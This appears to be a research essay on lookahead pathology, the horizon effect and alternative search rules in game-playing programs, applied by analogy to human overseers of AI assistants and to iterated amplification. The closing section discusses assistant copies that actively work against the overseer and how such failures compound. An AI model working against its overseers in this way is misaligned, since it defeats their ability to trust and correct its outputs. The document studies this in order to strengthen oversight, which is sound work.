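Kaindl's own explanation for why deeper search helps in chess is that evaluators mostly count pieces. If a rook can capture an undefended queen on the next move, the evaluator still counts the queen, and its score may be wrong by nine pawns. A search that reaches the capture corrects the score. Most positions in a chess search have a capture or something similar pending, and evaluators are much less reliable in these positions than in quiet ones. Kaindl built a model on these two observations but could not analyse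 it mathematically, so he called its agreement with practice a conjecture.

His account fits other evidence about which errors are dangerous. G. Schrüfer, who co-wrote a competitive chess program, showed in 1986 that even a two-valued model can escape pathology if errors are rare and the evaluator almost never underestimates the player whose turn it is. Such an underestimate is dangerous because overlooking the opponent's win after just one of the program's moves is enough to make a lost position look won. Kaindl, however, found no evidence that chess evaluators satisfy Schrüfer's condition.

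For an overseer using the maximum rule, the matching mistake is overlooking a good rebuttal. If judges almost never overlook one, a false claim is unlikely to pass merely because many people have argued for it. Judges who sometimes see a rebuttal that isn't there would cause less trouble, at least at that level. This is again an inference, and it depends on the same alternating tree.

### Testing three factors together, and then real games

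By 2010 the main candidate explanations for why deeper search sometimes hurts were the branching factor, granularity and value similarity, but most studies had varied only one at a time. Nau and colleagues simulated several kinds of artificial game tree to see how the three interact, then tested the predictions on two chess endgames, a modified version of Kalah and the eight-puzzle. In Kalah, players pick up the stones from one pit and drop them one by one into the pits that follow. In the eight-puzzle, a single player slides eight numbered tiles into order in a frame with one gap.

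The real games confirmed the trends from the artificial trees: more branches, coarser scores and less value similarity all made pathology worse. Zuckerman and colleagues summarize what happened in each game:

- In the chess endgames, deeper search helped on average, but between 5.5% and 9.2% of positions were pathological.
- In the eight-puzzle, 19.7% of positions were pathological.
- In Kalah, pathology appeared consistently throughout the game once the branching factor was high enough. Zuckerman and colleagues call it the first real game known to behave like this.

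Kaindl had listed Kalah with chess and checkers as games in which deeper search seems to help dramatically. The 2010 result shows that pathology can occur outside purely artificial trees, but it does not refute him outright, because the researchers had modified Kalah to make their experiments easier. The chess result shows that a program that benefits from deeper search overall can still do worse with it in one out of every eleven to eighteen positions.

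An overseer can partly control two of these three factors. Splitting each question into fewer parts lowers the branching factor, though it may make the leaf judgments harder, and asking judges for graded answers raises the granularity. Value similarity depends mostly on the subject. The parts of a report by one careful chemist may all be sound, but an argument whose steps are each right or wrong independently is more like Pearl's game. Nobody has tested whether the interactions found in game trees carry over to overseers.

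### Worse estimates and better moves in a rook endgame

The king-and-rook experiment by Sadikov and colleagues, which added noise to copies of an exact database, also tests these explanations. The database covers every legal position, 28,056 after accounting for symmetry, and the longest mates take 16 moves. The noise had standard deviations from a quarter of a move to 20 moves. Because there are so few positions, the researchers could store every position's result at each depth and use those results to compute the next, which let them search 32 moves ahead, counting both players' moves.

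The endgame has both features that were supposed to stop deeper search from making estimates worse in real games. Neighbouring positions have related values, and White can blunder at almost any time, since careless play loses the rook within two moves. Even so, as depth increased, the error in the estimates at best fell slightly or stayed level, and for some evaluators it grew.

Almost all of this came from a bias that the search created. White wants the shortest mate, so at the bottom of the tree the program takes the smallest of several noisy estimates, which is more likely than the others to be an underestimate. Black's choice of the largest value one level up doesn't undo this, because nearly all the values it chooses from are already too small. Most of the bias therefore appeared in the first two levels of search, and from then on the program consistently underestimated the distance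 to mate.

After Sadikov and colleagues subtracted the average bias from all the estimates, the remaining error fell sharply with search depth for the moderately noisy evaluators. Quality of play followed this corrected error. They had White play out 25,233 positions against a perfect Black and counted the extra moves White needed to mate. With noise of a quarter of a move, White played almost perfectly without any search. With somewhat more noise, play improved with depth and then levelled off. With noise that had a standard deviation of five moves or more, White could not force mate within the 50 moves allowed, however far the program looked ahead.

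The reason is simple arithmetic. Write the estimate for option i as

estimate_i = truth_i + s + u_i

where s is the error that all options share and u_i is the error particular to option i. Subtracting one option's estimate from another's removes s completely, so only the u terms can change which option comes out on top. Error correlation across options can even help: for a given total error, the more of it is shared, the more reliable the comparison.

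The effect of a shared error depends on which judgments share it. Suppose an overseer is comparing two plans for replacing a town's old pipes, and each assistant checks one claim about one plan. If all the assistants are equally optimistic about costs, both plans look too cheap and the ranking doesn't change. But if everyone checking the second plan relies on the same wrong price list, only that plan looks too cheap, and adding more assistants who use the list would make the overseer more confident without correcting the ranking.

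The bias from taking the best of several estimates cancels only if the options have been evaluated in the same way. Suppose the overseer scores each plan by its strongest argument, all the arguments are equally good, and each argument's score has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. The best of two scores will be too high by 0.56 points on average, and the best of ten by 1.54 points. A plan with ten arguments would then lead a plan with two by almost a point, just because it had more arguments. The rook endgame doesn't test this, since the program searched every line to the same depth. Sadikov and colleagues suggested studying what happens when some branches are searched more deeply than others.

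### Finding a path without an opponent

Deeper search can also lead to worse decisions in problems with only one player. *Thinking Too Much*, by Luštrek and Bulitko, examines a program that finds its way across maps from a commercial role-playing game. The program searches a fixed number of steps ahead, estimates the remaining distance to the goal from each place at the edge of the searched area, moves to the most promising one, and searches again. If a search shows that the goal is further away than the program had estimated, it raises the stored estimate for its current location.

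Luštrek and Bulitko gave the program 1,000 problems on five maps and tried every search depth from 1 to 10. In 92.8% of the problems, increasing the depth by one step made the route longer at least once. However, each problem had nine chances for this to happen, and the route got longer five or more times in only 4.2% of them. When they instead placed the program at individual points on the maps and checked only its next step, deeper search turned a right choice into a wrong one at just 3.9% of the points.

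Much of the difference came from how often the program searched. A program looking ten steps ahead searched once and then took all ten steps, while one looking a single step ahead searched after every move. When Luštrek and Bulitko made the program search after every step at all depths, the share of problems where some greater depth produced a longer route fell from 92.8% to 39.8%. The stored corrections also contributed, because programs with a short horizon relied on them more, which partly made up for their shallow search.

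An overseer of an AI agent must similarly choose between reviewing the plan thoroughly every ten steps and reviewing it briefly at every step. If the thorough reviews lead to worse results, the cause may be the nine unreviewed steps between them rather than the extra deliberation. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that a fair test of deeper deliberation should keep the number of reviews fixed.

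Part of the remaining pathology may come from optimistic estimates. The program's initial estimate is the distance across an empty map, so it is never too long and often too short. By choosing the lowest total, the program favours places whose distance it has underestimated most, and a deeper search gives it more such places to choose from. Pessimistic estimates, which err on the long side, should have the opposite effect. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results. Pessimistic estimates prevented pathology in the eight-puzzle, but optimistic estimates prevented it in small artificial trees.

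## The horizon effect in chess programs

Luštrek and Bulitko's pathfinding program favoured places whose distance to the goal it had underestimated. Chess programs can make a worse mistake of this kind. A program that cannot save a piece may give up others to delay the loss beyond the end of its search, and then count the piece as saved. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, named this the horizon effect. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973), he blamed an interaction between the evaluator and the rule that ends the search. If the evaluator cannot detect a threat at the point where the search stops, the threat has no influence on the choice of move.

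### A trapped bishop

In chess programming, a ply is a single move by one player. *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) gives an example with a search of three plies. A black pawn is attacking White's bishop. The bishop can retreat, but Black can then trap it by advancing a second pawn, so White will lose the bishop whatever happens. At the end of each line of moves, the program also checks whether either side can win material by a capture.

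Suppose a pawn is worth one point and a bishop or knight three. If the bishop retreats at once, Black's second pawn advances and the program calculates that it will lose the bishop for a pawn, a net loss of two points. But White can first push a pawn that attacks Black's knight. Black takes the pawn and the bishop retreats, which uses up the three plies. Black's trapping move is not a capture, so the final check doesn't include it, and the program calculates a loss of only one point.

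Applying the same rules to shallower searches gives these results:

| Search depth | Line the program expects | Expected change for White | Change once the bishop falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ply | Bishop retreats | 0 | −2 |
| 2 plies | Bishop retreats, black pawn advances | 0 | −2 |
| 3 plies | White gives up a pawn, Black takes it, bishop retreats | −1 | −3 |

When searching one or two plies ahead, the program doesn't detect that the bishop is doomed, and it plays the retreat, which loses no more than necessary. At three plies, it detects the danger and wastes a pawn in response.

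On the program's next turn, White's bishop is still in danger, and Berliner expected the program to give up a rook for Black's bishop to gain more time. White would then be heading for a loss of five points instead of two. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves, until they had turned a clear lead into a hopeless position.

*Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), a translation of a 1983 magazine article, describes an endgame that Black wins easily by letting White take a rook. Many programs of the time instead pushed four pawns, one after another, into the path of the bishop attacking the rook. White's bishop took all four, and the game was a draw.

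### Why searching deeper only moves the limit

*Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) describes a position in which even an eight-ply search may not be enough. White's bishop attacks Black's queen from the far corner, and the queen cannot leave the bishop's line because that would expose Black's king. In the full position, shown in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Horizon Effect*, Black is four points ahead, but losing the queen for the bishop would put Black two points behind.

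Black can block the bishop's path with a pawn, which the bishop takes, and can do this four times in eight plies. When the search stops, Black has lost four pawns but still has the queen, so the material is level. The program rates this above being two points behind, so it starts giving away pawns. Black then loses the queen too and is six points behind.

Each delay takes two plies, one for the delaying move and one for the reply, so a program that searches two plies deeper has to find just one more delay. It stops delaying only when it runs out of delaying moves or when they would give up more than the piece is worth. Some delays give up nothing, such as a harmless check to the opponent's king.

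Opinions differ on how much the horizon effect matters in practice. Kaindl cites a 1981 study in which Berliner found that the effect seldom changes the move played if the search is deep enough. The programmer Amir Ban, whom the Chessprogramming wiki quotes, argued in 1998 that horizon effects usually limit a program's strength more than its search depth does, and that searching deeper is a poor remedy. Both could be right, since a single bad move can lose a game that the program has otherwise played well.

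### Taking an advantage too early

Berliner called these futile delays the negative horizon effect. In the positive horizon effect, the program takes an advantage too early because a better version of that advantage lies beyond the search limit.

In one of Berliner's examples, White has a pawn near the end of the board, where it would be promoted to a queen. A three-ply search finds that advancing the pawn at once forces Black to give up a knight for it, which gains White two points. White could instead make two quiet bishop moves, which Black cannot prevent, and then promote the pawn for a gain of eight points. But the promotion falls outside the three plies, so the program counts no gain from this plan. It advances the pawn at once and then has to force checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which is difficult. Berliner thought a program should treat such a pawn like money in the bank,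 and compare the different ways of using it before choosing one.

A program can also time its moves so that it appears to achieve something impossible. In another example, White wants a knight on a strong central square, but Black can drive it away with a pawn. The program finds a five-ply line in which White first exchanges pawns and rooks, so that the knight arrives on the last ply and the search ends before Black can respond. White therefore makes the first exchange to gain an advantage that will last only one move.

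### Errors that the search seeks out

Depth pathology, as in Pearl's board-splitting game, has a different cause from the horizon effect. In the simplest models, the evaluator makes random errors at a fixed rate, and the program encounters them wherever they occur. The maximum rule still favours overrated positions, but the program can't create more of them, whereas a program with a doomed piece can do so by delaying the loss. Each successful delay leads to a position that the evaluator overrates for the same reason.

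Suppose an evaluator is right about 99% of positions, and the program has thirty moves, all of which lose a piece. If the errors are random and independent, the chance that it overrates at least one of the resulting positions is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. But if one of the thirty moves pushes the loss past the search limit, the program will overrate that position every time, and will choose the move if it appears to give up less than the piece. Testing the evaluator on ordinary positions would give little warning of this, because such positions may be rare except when the program's search selects for them.

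Averaging the scores of several evaluators reduces random errors, but it doesn't correct the horizon effect if all of them ignore the same threat. Deeper search can still improve play on average despite the horizon effect. The eight-move version of BELLE was the strongest in Thompson's tournament, but even it could have misplayed a position like Marsland's.

### Stopping only at quiet positions

The usual remedy is quiescence search. When the program reaches its normal depth limit, it keeps searching captures and perhaps a few other forcing moves until the position is quiet. Claude Shannon and Alan Turing recommended in the early 1950s that programs evaluate only quiet positions.

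Kaindl defines a position as n-ply-quiescent if the evaluator's direct score for it equals the score from searching n plies further. Whether a position is quiescent therefore depends on the evaluator as well as the game. The position after White's bishop retreats is not three-ply-quiescent, because Black can trap the bishop and then take it. An evaluator that recognised trapped bishops could have scored the position correctly without searching.

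Applying the full test everywhere would mean searching n plies deeper, so programs continue with only a few kinds of move and miss whatever they leave out. The program in Berliner's example already had a quiescence search, but it considered only captures. Marsland adds that such searches also do poorly with threats of checkmate and with moves that attack two pieces at once. The University of Vermont's *The horizon problem*, a course text, suggests that quiescence is even harder to judge in Go and reversi, where one move can capture or flip many pieces.

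Berliner concluded that a program should use the same rules before and after the limit. He built one, CAPS-II, that considered only about 1.5 to 3 moves per position but often searched ten plies, when the best programs of the time reached five. It solved some long combinations that those programs could not, but missed some short ones that an exhaustive search would have found. Berliner admitted that it did not play very good chess.

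### Following forcing lines further

Programs can also search particular lines more deeply. Richard Greenblatt's 1967 program searched any new best line two plies further to see whether it was still best. In Berliner's example, this would show that the bishop is still trapped. However, the extra search detects only threats that take one move to carry out.

Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) had their program ChipTest search further wherever one move was much better than all the others, a technique called singular extension. ChipTest had won the 1987 North American computer championship, and they credited the win more to this technique than to the program's speed. But the benefit depends on which other search techniques a program uses. Beal and Smith (1995) compared several extension rules on a fixed set of test positions, counting the positions the program had to examine. Singular extensions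 helped a great deal when added to a fixed-depth search, but did harm when added to one that already extended checks and recaptures and used null moves (testing what happens if a player passes).

Ken Thompson tried a simpler rule in BELLE, counting each capture as half a ply so that the program searched lines with many captures more deeply. He withdrew it after bad experiences in several games. Kaindl explains that programs mostly use captures to show that a move is bad, so BELLE was spending much more effort on lines it was about to reject.

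Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used a more elaborate system that looked for pairs of moves in which one player makes a threat and the other has few reasonable replies. Ideally such a pair would not count towards the depth limit, but Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in their paper *Deep Blue* that this almost always makes the search grow out of control. Instead, each pair added credit, often worth less than two plies, and the machine extended a line only after enough credit had built up. It kept a separate total for each player, and when one used credit for an extension, the other lost the same amount.

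This selective search reduced Deep Blue's ordinary search depth by about two plies. In three minutes it could still examine every line to about twelve plies, and tests on a smaller version suggested that some lines reached 40. Campbell and colleagues warn that horizon effects could still arise where the software passed positions to the chess chips, because the two searched by different rules.

h.g.muller (2006), in *Re*, a post on a computer chess forum, proposed giving each player a separate depth budget. A player who tries to delay a loss uses up only their own plies, while the opponent's forced replies are free. The opponent therefore still has enough depth left to carry out the threat. The program has to judge how forced each reply is, which muller measured by what the move captures plus how much it reduces the opponent's threats.

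### Inquiries with a fixed stopping point

An amplified overseer who stops after a fixed number of steps may also be subject to the horizon effect. This is an inference from chess, and it assumes that the overseer judges the case as it stands after the last step and that someone can raise points that demand an answer.

Suppose the town councillor holds a hearing on the water report and allows six statements. The report's author knows that the chapter on old pipes would not survive a serious challenge. Whenever the discussion approaches that chapter, the author admits a small mistake elsewhere, and the critic has to use a statement to follow it up. The hearing ends with several minor corrections and no change to the chapter. This differs from an argument so long that nobody can find the flaw, because the author knows about the flaw and keeps the others from reaching it.

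Like a chess program, an overseer can also make this mistake without an adversary. If the councillor compares repair plans by their five-year cost, the cheapest may be the one that postpones the main work until year six. The Chessprogramming wiki quotes Gerald Tripard, a former chess programmer, who saw the same pattern in politicians who win workers' support with generous pensions that fall due after the politicians leave office.

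It would be safer to stop when the question is settled, for example when someone has checked the disputed claim against its source, or when no serious challenge remains unanswered. But nobody knows in advance how long this will take. If the hearing has to end at a fixed time, the councillor could treat an unanswered challenge as unresolved instead of accepting the chapter by default. Separate time limits might also help, so that replying to side issues doesn't use up the critic's time, though somebody would then have to decide which replies were necessary.

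People who know where a search stops can also exploit that limit. Friedel did this to a commercial chess computer in 1983, in a position he would have lost against a human. He could have taken a knight at once, but the computer would then have won with its pawns. He moved his king one square away instead, leaving the knight under threat. The computer gave up two pawns to postpone losing the knight, which allowed Friedel to draw.

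## Other ways of combining answers in a search

Quiescence search and extensions change which positions a chess program evaluates, but the program still combines the evaluations by minimax. Minimax would be the right rule if the evaluations were exact. When they are estimates, it uses the largest one as if it were exact, even if an error made it the largest. So the pathology in Pearl's board-splitting game might come from minimax rather than from depth. One could test this by changing only the combination rule and keeping the boards, the evaluator and the depth the same.

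### The product rule

Pearl suggested treating each evaluation as the probability that the position is a win for the program. At the program's turn, it can win if at least one of its moves leads to a won position. At the opponent's turn, the program wins only if every move does. If the probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_b for the next positions are independent, then:

- at the program's turn, P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_b)
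- at the opponent's turn, P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_b

Suppose the program can move to B or C. The evaluator scores the two positions the opponent can reach from B at 0.5 each, and the two it can reach from C at 0.4 and 0.9. Minimax values B at 0.5 and C at 0.4, so the program plays B. The product rule values B at 0.25 and C at 0.36, so the program plays C. The opponent has two good chances of refuting B but only one of refuting C, and minimax counts only the best chance in each case.

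Nau tested the product rule on Pearl's game in 1983, using the share of ones on the board as the probability. With ten moves left, the chance of choosing correctly was as follows:

| Search depth | Minimax | Product rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.670 |
| 2 | 0.666 | 0.669 |
| 4 | 0.658 | 0.676 |
| 6 | 0.650 | 0.684 |
| 8 | 0.581 | 0.747 |

The two rules always choose the same move at depth 1, so the small difference there is due to chance in the simulation. At greater depths the product rule improves while minimax gets worse. The deeper evaluations therefore contained useful information that minimax was losing. Ties probably explain much of the difference at depth 8, where minimax gives most positions the same score.

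The product rule's better decisions did not win it many more games. When the two rules played each other 3,200 times at each search depth, the product rule never won more than 54% of the games with this evaluator. Nau found the result disappointing but could explain it. In a ten-move game with both players searching six moves ahead, only the first three moves can go wrong, because after that both players can search to the end of the game. Putting the two rules' accuracy on those three moves into a simple model of the game gave the product rule 53.9% of the wins, almost exactly the same as in the simulation.

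### When the probabilities are not independent

The product rule assumes that, once the estimates are known, learning that one position is won doesn't change the probability that another is won. Suppose instead that the same weak pawn decides both positions that can follow B. They are then won or lost together, so B is worth 0.5 rather than 0.25. C is worth 0.4 at most, so minimax is right to choose B and the product rule is wrong to reject it.

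Minimax would give exact probabilities if, whenever one position was won, every position with a higher estimate was won too. The product rule is exact when the positions' outcomes are independent. Most games probably lie between these two cases. In Nau's incremental games, where neighbouring positions have similar values, the two rules' accuracy never differed by more than 1.3%.

Chi and Nau (1987), in *Comparing Minimax and Product in a Variety of Games*, proposed predicting which rule would do better from the evaluator's rate of "heuristic flaws". A heuristic flaw occurs when, of two positions picked at random from the same depth, the one with the higher score is lost and the other is won. When the rate of these flaws is zero, minimax plays perfectly, but the product rule can still go wrong. In the example above, if every position scored above 0.45 is won and every other position is lost,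 then B is a win and C is a loss, but the product rule picks C.

Chi and Nau tested the idea on three-hole Kalah, a version with three pits on each side instead of six, which is small enough for a computer to search to the end. They ran two games from each of 1,000 random starting boards, so that the product rule and minimax each moved first once. With an evaluator that compared only the numbers of captured stones, the flaw rate was 13.5% and the product rule won 63.4% of games. With the best of their four evaluators, the flaw rate was 7.65% and the product rule won 51.2%. According to Chi and Nau, three-hole Kalah was the first widely known game in which the product rule had beaten minimax. For Othello, they cite a study by A. H. Teague in which minimax did better 63.1% of the time with a weak evaluator and 82.8% with a strong one.

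A small change to a game's rules can also change which method wins. In *Predicting the Performance of Minimax and Product in Game-Tree Searching* (Chi and Nau, 1986), the product rule won at four of six search depths in ordinary three-hole Kalah, where the game ends as soon as a player has no move. When a player with no move could pass instead, minimax won at five of the six. Early endings therefore seemed to favour the product rule here, although Pearl's work had suggested they would favour minimax.

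In *An Evaluation of Two Alternatives to Minimax* (1985), Nau, Purdom and Tzeng argued that neither minimax nor the product rule fits real play. In their view, minimax is best if the program will never revise its evaluation of a position it has already analysed, while the product rule is best if the estimates are independent probabilities and nobody makes a mistake after the first move. Real programs search again after every move and gradually become more accurate, so Nau and his colleagues tried an intermediate rule called average propagation. Counting only the boards of Pearl's game on which one rule won from both sides, average propagation at depth 6 won 73% against minimax and 72% against the product rule. In *On Optimal Game Tree Propagation for Imperfect Players* (1992), Baum proposed a similar compromise that is close to minimax near the top of the tree and closer to the product rule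 near the bottom. It beat both in Kalah, and Baum extended it to positions whose outcomes are correlated.

These rules share a practical drawback. A minimax program can skip any branch that cannot change its choice, a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. Under the product rule, every evaluation affects the result, so the program has to examine them all, and minimax can usually search deeper in the same amount of time. The product rule is also used in programs that try to solve a game completely, and Saffidine and Cazenave's *Developments on Product Propagation* describes a few games where it does this better than alpha-beta search.

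For an overseer, the choice of rule can matter more than the leaf judgments. Suppose the councillor's sixteen assistants each say that their claim is 95% likely to hold. The product rule gives the whole report a 44% chance of holding (0.95^16), while the minimum rule gives it 95%. The first figure is right if the claims are independent, and the second if they all depend on the same survey. The sixteen answers don't show which is the case. The point about overseers is inferred from the game results, and the figures assume that claims rated at 95% hold 95% of the time.

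### Error-minimizing minimax

Zuckerman and colleagues kept the maximum and minimum but had the program estimate how likely each value was to be wrong. Their error-minimizing minimax does three things at each position above the search limit:

1. It combines the values of the next positions as usual, and calculates the chance that the result is wrong.
2. It evaluates the position directly, with the evaluator's own error rate.
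3. It keeps whichever value has the lower chance of error.

Suppose the evaluator labels each position a win or a loss for the program and is wrong 10% of the time. The program can move to B or C, and the opponent then has two replies. Both replies to B look like wins for the program, so search rates B a win, with a 19% chance of error by the arithmetic used earlier for a single position. Evaluating B directly also gives a win, but with a 10% chance of error, so the program keeps the direct value. One reply to C looks like a loss, so search rates C a loss with only a 9% chance of error, and the program keeps the search value.

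The program concludes that it can win by playing B. This is wrong only if B and C are both really lost, which has a probability of 10% × 91%, or 9.1%. Ordinary minimax would have used the 19% figure for B and had a 17.3% chance of error, which is worse than the 10% from not searching.

Zuckerman and colleagues compared the two methods on 5,000 boards of Pearl's game, each lasting eleven moves, with an evaluator that was wrong 20% of the time. At depth 7, error-minimizing minimax made over 20% more correct decisions. Its accuracy dropped slightly between depths 7 and 9, because the program has to infer from its own evaluations which error formula applies. When the researchers supplied the true kind of each position, the drop disappeared. In another comparison with this evaluator, the product rule was pathological, although it had not been with Nau's, probably because Nau's evaluator gave graded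 scores and this one could return only two values.

The advantage shrank under more realistic conditions. The researchers created games partway between the incremental kind and Pearl's by giving some squares new random values. With an evaluator based on the share of winning squares, error-minimizing minimax did better than minimax only when they had replaced the values of about half the squares or more. In Kalah, it won more games than minimax at every depth, over 10,000 random games per comparison, but the researchers had simplified the rules in the same way as the 2010 study of lookahead.

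The method needs an error rate for the evaluator, which is not known for real evaluators. For the board game, the researchers used the share of squares belonging to the predicted loser, so if the predicted winner had twelve of the sixteen squares, the estimated error was 25%. For Kalah, they chose 20% by trial and error. The formulas also assume that errors are independent.

An overall error rate may not be the right measure either. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) tested planning programs that rely on a learned model of their surroundings. Noise in features that did not affect the decision was harmless at every planning depth, while noise in relevant features did more damage as the program planned further ahead. The program using the model with the highest total error still succeeded 70% of the time, because the errors were in features it never used.

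An overseer could apply the same method to a question and its parts. Suppose the councillor misjudges 15% of chapters when reading them whole, and four assistants, each wrong 10% of the time, check one of a chapter's four claims each. If all four say yes, there is a 34% chance that at least one claim is false, so the councillor should rely on a direct reading of the chapter. If one says no, the chapter is sound only if that assistant is wrong and the other three are right, which has a 7% chance, so the councillor should rely on the assistants. But if the assistants' errors always coincide, four yeses are wrong only 10% of the time, and the councillor should accept them.

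### Monte Carlo tree search

Averaging is another way to keep one mistaken evaluation from deciding the result. Monte Carlo tree search became popular in computer Go, where good evaluators were hard to write. As *Learning to Play* (2026) describes, the early Monte Carlo programs had no evaluator and instead played random moves to the end of the game to see who won. The most common version of the tree search, UCT, repeats these steps:

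1. Start at the current position and follow the tree down, choosing at each point the move with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n). Q is the average result of the move so far, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the number of visits to the position before it. At the opponent's turns, the results count in the opponent's favour.
2. On reaching a new position, add it to the tree and estimate its value.
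3. Include that value in the average of every position on the path.

When time runs out, the program plays the move with the best average. The constant c controls exploration. When it is low, the search concentrates on moves that have done well, and raising it spreads the search more evenly. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 2006 that UCT finds the best move if it runs for long enough. Khoi Nguyen and Raghuram Ramanujan, in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, asked whether UCT's choices could get worse before then.

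### Critical win-loss games

Nguyen and Ramanujan invented a family of games that a computer can generate from the top down, so that the true value of every position is known. Every move from a losing position loses. In a winning position, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, called the critical rate. No move is a mistake when γ = 0, and every winning position has only one right move when γ = 1.

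Take a game with two moves per position and γ = 1, and suppose the program has one winning move and one losing move. The equations in the paper give the share of positions below each move that are really won for the program:

| Levels below the move | Winning move | Losing move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
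| 3 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.25% | 6.25 points |

With b moves per position, each level multiplies the difference by 1 − γ(1 − 1/b). When γ = 1, the difference halves at each level if there are two moves and shrinks to a tenth if there are ten.

If UCT explores evenly, most of the positions it averages come from the deepest levels, where the two moves look almost alike. After 15 positions below each move, the winning move's average is 0.27 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. After 1,023 positions, it is only 0.01 higher, and exploring the bottom level unevenly could easily reverse the order. The averaging causes this problem, since the evaluator is perfect and minimax would choose correctly with it at any depth.

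Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that, when γ = 1, UCT with a budget of N positions is pathological for any c of at least √(N³ / (2 log N)), even with perfect evaluations. This is an extreme amount of exploration, since c must be at least about 8,500 when N = 1,000. In their experiments, however, pathology often appeared at much lower values of c.

They generated 500 games for each combination of settings, with 50 levels per game, and ran UCT for between 10 and 100,000 iterations. The evaluator made errors similar to those of the chess program Stockfish. With γ = 1, more search made UCT's decisions worse at every branching factor and exploration constant they tried. With γ = 0.9, this happened mainly with many branches and heavy exploration, and with γ = 0.5 it almost never happened. Minimax was also pathological in many of these games, despite the evaluator's fine-grained scores. In Pearl's game,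 UCT showed little or no pathology, though memory limits kept the boards small.

To see whether a wrong move is this likely to lose in real games, the researchers sampled chess positions from 10 and 36 plies into the game, about 20,000 for each histogram. They used a 20-ply Stockfish search to decide which side was winning. In 40–50% of the positions, more than nine tenths of the alternative moves gave the advantage to the other side. The measurement may overstate how often a move loses the game, because it counts even a change from a slight advantage to a slight disadvantage. It also doesn't show that UCT gets worse at chess with more time, and the paper leaves pathology in real games to later work.

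### Tree search with language models

A similar decline has since appeared outside games. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) had an older language model, Llama2-7B, solve school maths problems one sentence at a time. A second network estimated how promising each possible next sentence was, and a tree search like AlphaZero's used these estimates to choose among them. Accuracy was 56.0% with a small search budget, 56.7% with a medium one and 53.6% with a large one. On a number puzzle, accuracy rose from 74.4% to 84.3% as the budget grew, then fell to 82.9%.

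The cause was that the search kept returning to a few early favourites and neglected alternatives that might have been better. Larger budgets made this imbalance worse. This is nearly the opposite of the cause in Nguyen and Ramanujan's theorem. Ugadiarov and colleagues replaced the selection method with one based on Sequential Halving, which tries every candidate before dropping any. With eight candidates and 24 trials, it tries each candidate once and keeps the best four, tries those twice each and keeps the best two, then tries those four times each. Accuracy on the maths problems then rose with every increase in budget, reaching 58.4%, without any change to the language model or the network that scored the sentences.

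Better selection cannot fully make up for a poor evaluator. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared repeated independent attempts at a problem with searches that used a verifier, a model trained to score partial solutions, to choose which ones to continue. The guided searches did better with few samples, but in one test they were about 20% behind by 32 samples. They were still improving, though more slowly, so this is not depth pathology, but it shows that an unreliable verifier can waste much of the benefit of extra computation.

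### What each rule needs to know about the errors

The product rule and error-minimizing minimax both depend on independence. The product rule also needs leaf values that are accurate as probabilities, and error-minimizing minimax needs to know how often the evaluator is wrong. UCT can run without either kind of information. But it averages evaluations, which removes errors only if they are at least partly independent, and averaging can go wrong even with perfect evaluations when good and bad moves lead to similar mixtures of positions.

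An overseer could estimate the error rate by having experts recheck a sample of leaf judgments, at least on questions that experts can settle. Testing for independence takes more work, because the overseer has to count how often two related judgments are both wrong. With a 10% error rate, both judgments should be wrong in about five of 500 pairs if the errors are independent, and in about 50 if they always coincide. The two judgments in a pair would have to come from the same part of the tree, since judgments on unrelated questions could look independent even if all the assistants working on any one question relied on the same faulty source.

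## Trees of fallible assistants in iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, all of the overseer's assistants are copies of one AI model, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Each round builds a new assistant out of many calls to the previous one. Paul Christiano, who proposed the method, called the resulting gain in ability "capability amplification", because many fast, weak agents act together as one slower, stronger agent. In 2016 he pointed out that this gain also brings more chances to fail, because the team relies on many decisions.

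### How failures multiply from round to round

A model that learns to imitate a team copies its failures as well as its abilities. Suppose a person consults ten copies of an assistant, each copy fails 1% of the time, and a single failure ruins the result. The team then fails almost 10% of the time (1 − 0.99^10). If the next model imitates the team perfectly, a team of ten copies of that model fails 63% of the time. Starting with a better assistant only delays the problem. If the first assistant fails once in a million calls, the failure rate still reaches 63% after six rounds.

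Christiano used "failure" to mean that a copy actively works against the overseer, which is worse than giving a wrong answer. In his model, a copy fails in this way with probability ε and behaves well on every input with probability 1 − ε. One failed copy could push the team's answer in any direction. The damage from ordinary mistakes depends on how the assistants' answers are combined and on whether the assistants err together.

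Christiano noted that failures spread less if developers train the new model by reward instead of imitation. An overseer who fails 1% of the time changes the average reward for an action by only about 0.01, so the model should still learn to avoid very bad actions. A model trained to imitate the same overseer would learn to fail 1% of the time.

### Repair by voting

Christiano called the task of making an assistant fail less often reliability amplification. Engineers have an easy recipe for this in ordinary computing, which is to run the calculation three times and take the majority answer. If each run is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when exactly two runs are wrong, which has probability 3e²(1 − e), or when all three are, which has probability e³. Together these make

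3e² − 2e³

so an error rate of 10% becomes 2.8%, and one of 5% becomes 0.7%.

The next table shows how often an overseer who requires every part to hold would reject a true claim, if each assistant has a 5% error rate.

| Parts | Independent errors | Errors always coincide | Independent errors, three votes per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 5% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 5% | 2.9% |
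| 16 | 56% | 5% | 11% |
| 64 | 96% | 5% | 37% |

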